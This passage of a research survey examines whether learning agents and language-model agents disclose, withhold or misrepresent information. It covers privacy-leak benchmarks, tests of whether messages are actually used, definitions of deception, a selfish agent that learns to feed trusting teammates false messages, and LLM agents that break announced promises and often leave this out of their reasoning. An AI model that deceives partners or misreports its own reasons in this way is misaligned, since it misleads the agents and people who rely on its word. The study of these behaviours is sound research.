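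Agents trained by trial and error get repeated feedback as a matter of course, so they might learn to distrust silence. But there appears to be no experiment that tests unravelling directly on learning agents. The closest work changes some part of the problem:

- Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MIXTALK, in which one language model tries to persuade another with a mixture of verifiable and unverifiable claims.
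- Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models judge historical criminal trials. Larger models revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they eventually saw all the evidence, so they never had to interpret an omission.
- *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) works out an equilibrium in which honest sellers attach a guarantee and buyers avoid any listing without one. The buyers' inference is the one that drives unravelling, but the guarantee is a promise backed by money rather than a proven fact.

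Researchers could test this directly by training buyers and sellers together in the seller game above and checking whether the cutoff for disclosure settles near the value calculated for each version of the game.

### Language models that say too much

Most experiments on disclosure by language models test whether an agent can do its job without revealing what it should keep private, not whether a receiver's suspicion forces it to disclose facts. The main finding is that agents often reveal too much, whereas the HiddenBench groups failed to share facts they had no reason to hide.

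*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiation scenarios for three to seven agents, on subjects such as budgets and university admissions. Each agent has private information that affects what it can accept, so it cannot ignore that information. In one scenario, a power commissioner wants a quick agreement because a secret data centre will soon raise demand by 15 per cent. He can push for speed, but explaining why would break a confidentiality agreement.

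In half the tests, the instructions listed what each agent had to keep private and the penalties for revealing it. In the other half, the agent had to work this out from its role. Another model then read each transcript and judged whether it gave the private facts away:

| Model | Leaked without explicit instructions | Leaked with explicit instructions | Leaked in full with explicit instructions |
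|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Explicit instructions helped only a little. Most leaks were hints rather than plain statements. For example, the commissioner mentioned "urgent pressures" and a new project. An agent that has to justify its demands may find it hard to avoid hinting, and a careful listener could sometimes infer the secret from the demands alone.

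These conversations rarely produced agreement. GPT-4, which agreed most often, reached a deal in only 13.5 per cent of negotiations without explicit instructions and 9.2 per cent with them. Juneja and colleagues report that agents tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements when they leaked more private information, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and success. But GPT-5 leaked least and generally satisfied the most requirements, so a more capable agent may do better on both.

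Discretion also includes telling the right people. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 workplace scenarios, where three to five agents could post publicly or send direct messages. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The human resources agent must explain the rules without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

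The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of four measures: sharing permitted facts with the right recipient through the right channel, asking the right agent for missing facts, getting those facts quickly, and protecting secrets. A poor result on any one of them therefore lowers the total sharply. The best score was 0.62, from GPT-5 with a "coach", a separate call to the same model that writes notes before each turn on the other agents' information and goals. Without the coach, GPT-5 scored 0.53.

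Asking was the weakest skill for every model. GPT-5 with the coach scored 0.78 for sharing but only 0.29 for asking. In about 80 per cent of failed requests across the models, the agent never asked, rather than asking the wrong agent or using the wrong channel. The instructions listed what each agent could share, but the agent had to work out what it was missing. Agents did most of their exchanging in the first four rounds, although conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average.

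With the coach, GPT-4o's sharing score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its rate of serious privacy violations fell from 9.2 to 1.9 per cent. Some of the benefit of such notes may come from keeping organised records. YS and colleagues checked this with a related method that keeps a running account of the other agents' beliefs. This method raised GPT-4o's overall score to 0.40, compared with 0.33 when the notes had the same structure but covered only the agent's own plans.

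Agents may also leak private facts when no task calls for it. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 language-model agents, each with a profile of about 97 private facts about an invented human user. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies, and roughly 2,500 of these revealed something private.

Replies contained a leak 12.8 per cent of the time when the previous reply did, compared with 1.6 per cent when it did not. Priyanshu and colleagues attribute this to social contagion, but the topic may explain part of it. Leak rates ranged from under 2 per cent in some technical communities to over 16 per cent in one for introductions, so leaks would tend to follow one another in some threads even if no agent influenced another.

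Priyanshu and colleagues then placed single agents in a frozen copy of the network, often adding popular posts that shared private details. Telling the agents not to reveal anything cut the number of leaking messages from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. A small language model judged which messages leaked information, and they regard the rates as an upper bound.

### When agents know each other's exact values

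Whether an agent should reveal a fact depends on what others will do with it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including several from late 2026. Pairs of agents bargained over one item or swapped goods, and groups of six took part in an auction. The experimenters decided what each agent knew about the others at the start, so the results show the effects of disclosure rather than the agents' willingness to disclose. With "least" information, an agent knew only its own values. "Coarse" information added a hint about the others, such as which good the other agent preferred, and "full" information added the others' exact values.

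Too little information made good trades harder to find. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved half the possible gain with the least information, all of it with coarse information, and 75 per cent with full information, when one agent pressed for better terms. Longer conversations partly made up for missing information. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points with the least information, but only 2.8 points with full information.

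Across the 90 markets for swapping two goods, exact values helped some models and hurt others. Moving from coarse to full information raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all the gains with coarse information, so exact values could do little except help it judge how much to demand.

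The bargaining results resemble Ali and colleagues' theory. When the agents could exchange only two messages, the first made an offer and the second had to accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 68.8 per cent of the gain with coarse information and 97.3 per cent with full information. When the buyer moved first with full information, sellers got 0.4 per cent. Longer conversations made the split somewhat more even for GPT-5.1 and several other models, because the second agent could make a counteroffer.

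Full information was most harmful in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price simultaneously, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller can supply it for 30. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for 80 while the buyer offers 40, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 60. Moving from coarse to full information lowered total gains from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent for Grok 4.7.

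Exact values became more useful when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods to swap instead of two, sharing exact values produced higher gains than sharing coarse information for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. Exact values also worked well when Erdogan and colleagues gave them to a mediator, which proposed the trade with the largest total gain and left both agents free to refuse. The mediator achieved nearly the best possible result in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information than with exact values.

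## Do agents trained by trial and error learn to mislead, and how can one tell?

A false message misleads nobody if the receiver ignores it. If a salvage robot finds valuables in the east wing and radios "east wing empty", the lie has no effect on a rival that searches every wing anyway. To show that a learning agent misleads others, one must therefore first show that they act on its messages. It isn't enough that the messages look meaningful, because trained agents can send such messages even when no other agent uses them.

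### Messages that nobody uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two things that observers easily confuse: positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

Agents signalled without listening in some very simple games. In each round, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs for both of them. One sent a symbol, the other sent one back, and then both chose an action simultaneously. Sending a message did not reduce an agent's payoff, and the agents' interests partly overlapped, so each could gain from knowing what the other would do.

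After training, an agent's symbol helped to predict its next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this link by mutual information, which is zero when two things are unrelated. In games with two actions, it averaged 0.20. They also trained agents whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery, so that nothing these agents sent could affect anyone. The link between these agents' original symbols and their actions was again 0.20. Such a link therefore doesn't show that agents are communicating, though a reader of the logs could mistake it for agents announcing their plans.

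The link between messages and actions arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose both. Training makes those layers group situations by the best action, and the part that produces messages takes this grouping as input. It therefore tends to give different symbols for different actions, even if it has learned nothing itself. The link was still 0.17 when Lowe and colleagues left the message part untrained, but it fell to 0.03 when they gave messages a separate network.

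The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because they could see both agents' payoffs. A program predicted an agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

### Swapping the message

To test for listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. The researcher holds the situation fixed, swaps one message for another and records how the receiver's choice changes. In a given situation,

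influence = sum of p(m) × p(a | m) × log₂[p(a | m) ÷ p(a)] over all messages m and actions a

Here p(m) is how often the sender sends message m in that situation, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver chooses action a after reading m, and p(a) is the average of that probability over all messages.

Suppose a sender uses messages A and B equally often. The receiver goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so it goes left half the time overall. Message A then contributes half of

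0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53

and B contributes the same amount, which makes the influence 0.53 bits. The most that two messages could achieve is 1 bit. If the receiver went left 70 per cent of the time after either message, every logarithm would be zero and so would the influence.

The influence of messages has to be calculated separately for each game. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully, and the receiver does best by copying that move in half the games and doing the opposite in the other half. If the games are pooled, the receiver goes left half the time whatever it hears, so the messages seem to have no effect. But within each game, the message determines the receiver's move, and the influence is 1 bit.

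In 89.3 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games, the influence was within 2 per cent of the value that the researchers' version of the measure gives for messages with no effect.

Cutting the channel is a less reliable test than the swap, because a network that has never received a blank message may behave badly when it gets one, even if the messages carried no information. The swap is also limited. Lowe and colleagues applied it to one symbol and the receiver's next action, so their version would miss a message that changes behaviour ten steps later.

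More recent work swaps messages between problems to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. On school mathematics problems, a message about a different problem lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.17 percentage points. A message about the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points, so the net loss was only 1 point even though the receiver was responding to the messages.

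A swap can also show whether a false message would lead the receiver to a particular false conclusion. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing the fact that the sender held changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 per cent of examples, and in 72.9 per cent the receiver chose the answer that matched the replacement. A sender with a reason to lie could exploit such a receiver.

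### What should count as deception?

After establishing that the receiver listens, one must still decide which messages deceive it. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) quotes Bond and Robinson's (1988) definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. This definition is functional, meaning that it depends on what the message does and leaves open what the sender had in mind. That suits learning agents, because people disagree about whether such agents have beliefs or intentions.

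Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give a more exact functional account. They compare what the receiver does with what it would do if it could see the facts for itself. In an equilibrium, the sender has an incentive to deceive the receiver about a fact if three conditions hold:

- The receiver would decide differently if the sender switched to some worse strategy.
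- The sender would lose this influence if the receiver could see the fact.
- The receiver decides differently from how it would if it could see the fact.

The account covers omissions as well as false statements. It also covers a sender that blocks access to information it does not have, and a sender that misleads only as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Other accounts of deception require intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues for causal games, which are diagrams of what affects what in a game. Under this definition, a sender deceives a receiver about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it.

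The definition ties each of these psychological-sounding terms to behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another strategy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

The example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. The commander can defend or retreat. The enemy sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The commander gets 2 points if the enemy does not attack, and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

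In equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only an army that retreats. A weak army that defends gets 2 points, whereas retreating would bring an attack and only 1 point. The enemy treats this weak army as it would a strong one, so the enemy has a false belief. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the commander of a weak army would retreat and get 3 points, so the commander must have defended in order to prevent an attack. The commander also defends whatever it sees, so it does not count as believing that its army is strong, and all three conditions are met.

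Ward and colleagues' functional account leads to the same conclusion, because an enemy that could see the weak army would attack it. In other cases the definitions give different results. Suppose a salvage robot with a broken sensor reports that the east wing is empty, its rival turns away, and the robot later stumbles on the valuables. Bond and Robinson's definition counts this as deception, because the message was false and the robot gained. The intention-based definition does not, because the robot believed its own report. Bond and Robinson's definition, unlike the other two, would also count an exaggerated request that the receiver corrects exactly, like those in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, even though nobody ends up with a false belief.

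Researchers can apply the intention test to a trained agent by training it again with a receiver whose response never changes. If the false messages disappear, the agent was sending them for their effect on the receiver. If they persist, they may be a by-product of the network, like the symbols in Lowe and colleagues' games.

### A selfish agent in a trusting team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok) gives the clearest demonstration of learned deception. Agents moved around a grid and sent lists of numbers to others within range, which combined these with their own and passed on the result. In a coverage task, six agents earned reward for entering unvisited cells. A second version rewarded them only for unvisited cells in the right-hand half of the grid. In a path-planning task, 16 agents earned reward for each step at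 their own goals, and no two could occupy the same cell.

The researchers first trained each team to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. They ran this stage with and without messages from the selfish agent. Finally, they let the team train again. The table shows average reward per agent, with the team's figure first and the selfish agent's second:

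| Task | Original team | Selfish agent, no messages | Selfish agent, with messages | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Coverage, right half only | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in every task, while its teammates lost between a fifth and two-thirds of theirs. Nobody had told the agent to harm them, but it also gained nothing from their rewards.

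Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate program to use a cooperative agent's message to reconstruct what that agent had seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions in the three tasks scored 0.82, 0.66 and 1.00 for cooperative agents in the examples shown, but 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 for the selfish one. The low scores could just mean that the selfish agent used a different code, but its teammates could not learn a new one. They read its messages by the old code, and their internal estimates of which cells were already covered became wrong. In an environment with nothing to compete for, sending messages made no difference to the results.

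The messages therefore changed what the receivers did, gave them a false picture and benefited the sender. The test without competition suggests that the selfish agent sent false messages because they increased its reward. This is not quite the intention test, because it changed the environment rather than holding the receivers' response fixed.

The selfish agent also had help that a real rival would lack, because its training program could calculate how each small change to the agent's messages would alter its teammates' actions, much as DIAL does for a cooperative team. An agent that could observe only its own rewards would probably take much longer to find such effective lies.

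Retraining restored most of the team's reward and left the selfish agent worse off than if it had never sent a message. In the right-half task, the retrained team did much better than an ordinary team without messages, which scored 38.9. Its members had probably learned to discount the selfish agent while still using one another's reports. In the full coverage task, however, the retrained team scored slightly less than a team without messages (63.2).

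### Robots that hid their food

Agents can also learn to mislead by hiding information. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) studied this in accurate simulations of small wheeled robots. The robots improved by artificial evolution, a form of trial and error that copies the most successful controllers with random changes in each generation and discards the rest.

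Mitri and colleagues studied groups of ten robots that shared an arena with a food source and a poison source, both glowing red. A robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also flash a blue light that others could see from a distance. There were 100 groups, and the top-scoring 20 per cent of robots produced the next generation. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, for 500 generations each.

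The robots' blue light revealed where food was before any robot had evolved to use it as a signal. Robots that found food stayed there, so even random flashing made the area around the food brighter than the rest of the arena. Other robots evolved to approach the light. But only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that flashed there attracted competitors.

Once the flashing could evolve, robots began to keep their lights off near food. The information in the light peaked in generation 16, at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell sharply. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed near food, though 11.2 per cent still flashed there more than half the time.

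The information in the light never fell to zero. As the light became less useful, robots responded to it less, so a robot flashing near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by it. Selection against flashing weakened until random mutations could sustain some of it. Mitri and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Flashing near food fell by a third, but the light remained just as informative, because the robots had also become better at finding food and more of them crowded around it.

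These robots withheld information more than they deceived one another, because the remaining light still pointed towards the food on average. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* describes an earlier experiment by Floreano and others (2007) in which robots competing for food came to mislead their rivals.

### Biased advice and bluffing

In both experiments, a receiver would have done better to ignore a misleading sender, but biased advice can be worth following. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), a sender guided a receiver around a grid of apples and diamonds. Only the receiver could move, and it earned reward only for apples. The sender could see the whole grid. Before each episode, the sender set the probability p that it would recommend the best move for the receiver. The rest of the time, it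 recommended the best move for itself.

When the sender wanted only diamonds and the receiver could see about a tenth of the grid, the sender learned to set p at or near zero. The receiver collected about 15 apples and 69 diamonds per episode and averaged a reward of −6.26. It would have done worse alone (−20.81) because it would have spent much of its time wandering. When the receiver could see about half the grid, its reward rose to 35.34 (11.69 alone). It relied more on its own view, and when the two agents' interests partly overlapped, the sender also gave more honest advice.

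The same researchers tested a game much like the one with the prosecutor and the judge. A professor recommends students, one in three of whom is strong, and wants a recruiter to hire all of them. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The learning professor often settled on recommending 45 per cent of the weak ones. It also found a second code that worked about as well, recommending no strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones, so that a missing recommendation became the good sign.

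Card games provide a simpler way to count lies. In Coup, players hold hidden cards and can claim to have cards they don't. If an opponent challenges a claim and it was false, the liar loses a card; if the claim was true, the challenger loses one. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained an agent only to win, while its network also learned to predict how often each move would lead to a successful lie. After training, the researchers could add this prediction to, or subtract it from, the agent's estimate of each move's value.

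With the prediction added at full weight, up to 70 per cent of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often. With the prediction subtracted, it almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before. Lying therefore contributed little to its success, perhaps because bluffing is rarely worthwhile in the game. The 70 per cent figure comes from an agent that the researchers had steered towards lying, so it is weak evidence of how often agents lie without such steering. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes agents that designers reward for manipulating an observer's beliefs from agents that come to deceive without such a reward.

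### When misleading pays

The selfish agent and the robots had separate rewards and competed for something limited. Separate rewards alone are not enough for agents to learn to mislead. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one agent knew a fact that would have helped another, but it could earn its full reward without the other's help, so it had nothing to gain from telling the truth or from lying. Agents trained on their own rewards did not learn to share the fact, and the pair did no better than agents with no communication channel.

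The receivers had also learned to rely on the messages before anyone exploited them. Blumenkamp and Prorok's team had trained with honest partners, and the robots had evolved to follow the light while it still led to food. Cao and colleagues' self-interested negotiators had no such period and learned to ignore each other's symbols, so a lie would have had no effect. A sender that wants to keep a receiver's trust has to lie sparingly. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language-model agent reporting the values of grid cells to a competitor usually changed them by only one point, which kept its reports believable.

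Finally, the receivers adapted more slowly than the senders. The team in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment could not adapt until the researchers let it retrain. The robots evolved together, but their response to the light still lagged behind. The light was most informative in generation 16, while their attraction to it kept growing until generation 36. By contrast, the receiver in Calvano and colleagues' simulations could correct for exaggeration as soon as it appeared.

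But a receiver that keeps learning is not always safe, because a rival may be able to interfere with its learning. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) analyses a player that improves by trying small random changes and keeping those that seem to work. An opponent that can find out which change the player is about to try can adjust its own action to make a good change look bad. For example, a shop might test a slightly higher price each Monday, and a competitor that knew this could discount its own goods on Mondays. The shop would conclude that higher prices drive customers away, and it would cut its prices further the more closely it followed its results.

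## Do language-model agents keep their word to one another?

Agents often tell each other what they plan to do next. An observer can easily check such an announcement against what the sender then does. If the two differ, the sender has broken a promise, whatever its motive. It has deceived someone only if another agent believed the announcement and the sender stood to gain from that belief.

Experiments published in 2026 found that language-model agents often do something other than what they announced. How often depends heavily on the game, and some of the deviations harmed nobody.

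### Promises the models had not made

In April, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** Diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- **El Farol Bar:** Each player goes to a bar or stays at home. The bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** Everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers, but volunteers earn slightly less than the others.
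- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each player catches 0 to 5 fish. If the total is more than three per player, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything.
- **Public Goods:** Each player puts 0 to 5 tokens into a pot, which grows by half and is shared equally.
- **Weakest Link:** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Effort is costly, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

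Shi and colleagues told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty. They put each scenario to each model five times and used its most common answer. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

That figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Shi and colleagues paired every announcement a model could be given with every relevant pattern of announcements by the others. A player that ignored its own announcement would therefore match it by accident half the time in the three games with two options, and one time in six in the games with six options. On average, it would break 66.7 per cent of its announcements. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7 per cent in groups of three, four and five, so its score is no evidence that its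 announcements affected its choices.

The overall figure is somewhat below this yardstick, which suggests that announcing an action made some models more likely to take it. The effect was strongest for Qwen3-30B, which never broke an announcement in the Public Goods game, even though keeping them lowered its payoff. But it was also the least consistent model, and its five answers to the same scenario often differed.

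The study's main weakness is that the researchers assigned the announcements, so the promise each model broke was not its own. No other agents took part, so nobody could rely on the promise or be misled by it. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably also break its own, but this experiment could not test that.

They also looked at whether the models acknowledged what they were doing. GPT-5.1 read the brief reasoning that came with each broken announcement and rated it on a five-point scale. The two lowest ratings covered reasoning that did not mention the announcement, or mentioned it without acknowledging the change:

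| Model | Announcements broken | Share of these not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 70% |

The agents broke 20,428 announcements, and in 54 per cent of cases they did not acknowledge doing so. The share is above half for only four of the nine models, although Shi and colleagues describe unacknowledged breaking as the pattern for most of them.

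### Who gains from a broken promise?

Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and they get nothing. If the first player catches one fish instead, the lake survives and everyone is better off.

Shi and colleagues sorted broken announcements by their effects, assuming that the other players kept their word. They also calculated how often models broke their word in each way when the game gave them the chance:

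| Type | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

The models seem much more willing to break a promise when nobody else loses by it. But individual models differ widely from the average for selfish breaks. In the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, where every profitable break hurts the group, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promises every time or nearly every time they could profit by it. With three diners, DeepSeek-v3.2 never did, and always ordered the cheap dish whatever it had supposedly announced.

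The sorting also assumes that others keep their word. A player that announces it will volunteer and then does not may expect someone else to step in. If no one else has announced that they will, the scheme counts the broken promise as sabotage, although the player was trying to gain.

### Promises the models made themselves

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models choose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose an action privately. Afterwards they saw everyone's actions and rated how much they trusted one another.

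The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of a single model. The second figure is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% broken, 100% planned | 27% broken, 98% planned | 98% broken, 100% planned |
| El Farol Bar | 49% broken, 32% planned | 37% broken, 74% planned | 99% broken, 100% planned |
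| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% broken, 54% planned | 54% broken, 89% planned | 10% broken, 28% planned |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% broken, 4% planned | 62% broken, 44% planned | 66% broken, 87% planned |
| Public Goods | 26% broken, 92% planned | 20% broken, 92% planned | 88% broken, 95% planned |
| Weakest Link | 15% broken, 76% planned | 0% broken | 25% broken, 75% planned |

The rates ranged from zero for Claude in the Weakest Link game to 98.6 per cent for Llama in the El Farol Bar game. Each model also varied widely across games, so a single "honesty score" would mean little. Across the whole table, the models had already planned to break about four in five of the announcements they broke.

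Incentives explain part of the pattern. In the Weakest Link game, an agent does best by matching the lowest effort it expects from the others, so it has good reason to keep its announcement if its partners believe it. The Claude agents all announced and chose the highest effort, which earned each of them the maximum of 5. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is always worth 3.8 more to the diner who orders it, so an agent that promises to order the cheap one gains by breaking its promise, even if the others believe it.

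When GPT-5.2 agents broke their word in the Volunteer's Dilemma, they mostly hadn't planned to, and may have been reacting to what other agents said. An agent that has offered to volunteer can reasonably withdraw after hearing others offer too. But if all of them withdraw, nobody volunteers and each loses 5. GPT-5.2 agents averaged −0.73 in this game, so there must have been no volunteer fairly often.

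### Announcing the selfish move and making the cooperative one

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents generally announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Each earned 2 per round, the result when everyone orders the expensive dish. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99, almost exactly what agents earn when everyone orders the cheap dish.

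The Llama agents' false announcements therefore harmed nobody. They are also hard to explain as a strategy, because expecting others to order expensively gives a diner no extra reason to order cheaply. Although the agents cooperated in almost every round, they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that a player would definitely defect or lie.

Llama agents behaved similarly in the El Farol Bar game. Nearly all announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, which earned them nothing. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each without reducing the others' payoffs.

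### Did the agents become more honest?

In several games, agents broke fewer promises as they gained experience:

| Model and game | Broken in first round | Broken in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 21% |
| Claude, Public Goods | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% | 5% |
| Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% |
| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2, Weakest Link | 57% | 11% |
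| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33% |

More honest announcements did not always bring more cooperation. In the last round of the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 5.03, barely above the 5 they would get if nobody contributed. Their announcements had become more honest mostly because they stopped promising to contribute, not because they started contributing. Claude agents in the same game rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they cooperated more, though full cooperation would have earned them 7.50. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish almost every time but began to announce that they would.

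Shi and colleagues report that promise-breaking increased only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's trend in that game is less clear. Its agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements in the first round, when nobody volunteered in any of the 20 trials. The rate fell to 41 per cent in the second round, then rose to 70 per cent.

Other combinations hardly changed. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90 per cent of their announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, while ordering the same dish each time. Talk can make agents' play steadier, but steady play does not mean that they do what they announce.

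### When different models play together

Mixing models produced large differences in payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round on average, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Letting the Llama agent announce last, after hearing everyone else, lowered its payoff further, to 0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they all ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.

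Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. An agent that orders a cheap dish because it believes the others' promises to do the same ends up paying for their expensive ones.

The payoffs fit part of this account. They are what one would expect if the other agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. But in all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though the others had announced the expensive one. A model that followed announcements would have ordered the expensive dish. When the Llama agent announced first, the Claude agents' orders matched its announcement 80 per cent of the time, but its own orders matched their announcements only 55 per cent. Llama may simply tend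 to order the cheap dish.

Llama sometimes won, however. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents.

One agent can earn far more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent that announced last among four Llama agents earned 8.55 per round, compared with 0.04 for the others. The Llama agents had announced that they would go but mostly stayed home, which left the bar free. They earned about as little when they played only with each other.

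### What plans and reasoning reveal about intent

A plan written before the announcement is better evidence of intent than an explanation written afterwards. If an agent plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then follows its plan, the false announcement was probably not an accident or a change of mind. But the plan is text that the model produced on request. The prompt contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The agent also saw its plan again before the announcement and before the action, which made the plan easier to follow.

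An agent's plan may also not show why it made a false announcement. For example, the Llama agents that announced the expensive dish had planned to do so, but for no obvious purpose. Ward and his colleagues' intention test, which fixes the receivers' responses, could help identify the purpose, but neither study used it.

The explanations in the April study are weaker evidence. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement that it would catch no fish, and it then caught five. The model's reasoning was "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", so it had invented a motive for an announcement it had not chosen. The judge gave this reasoning the highest rating for strategic awareness.

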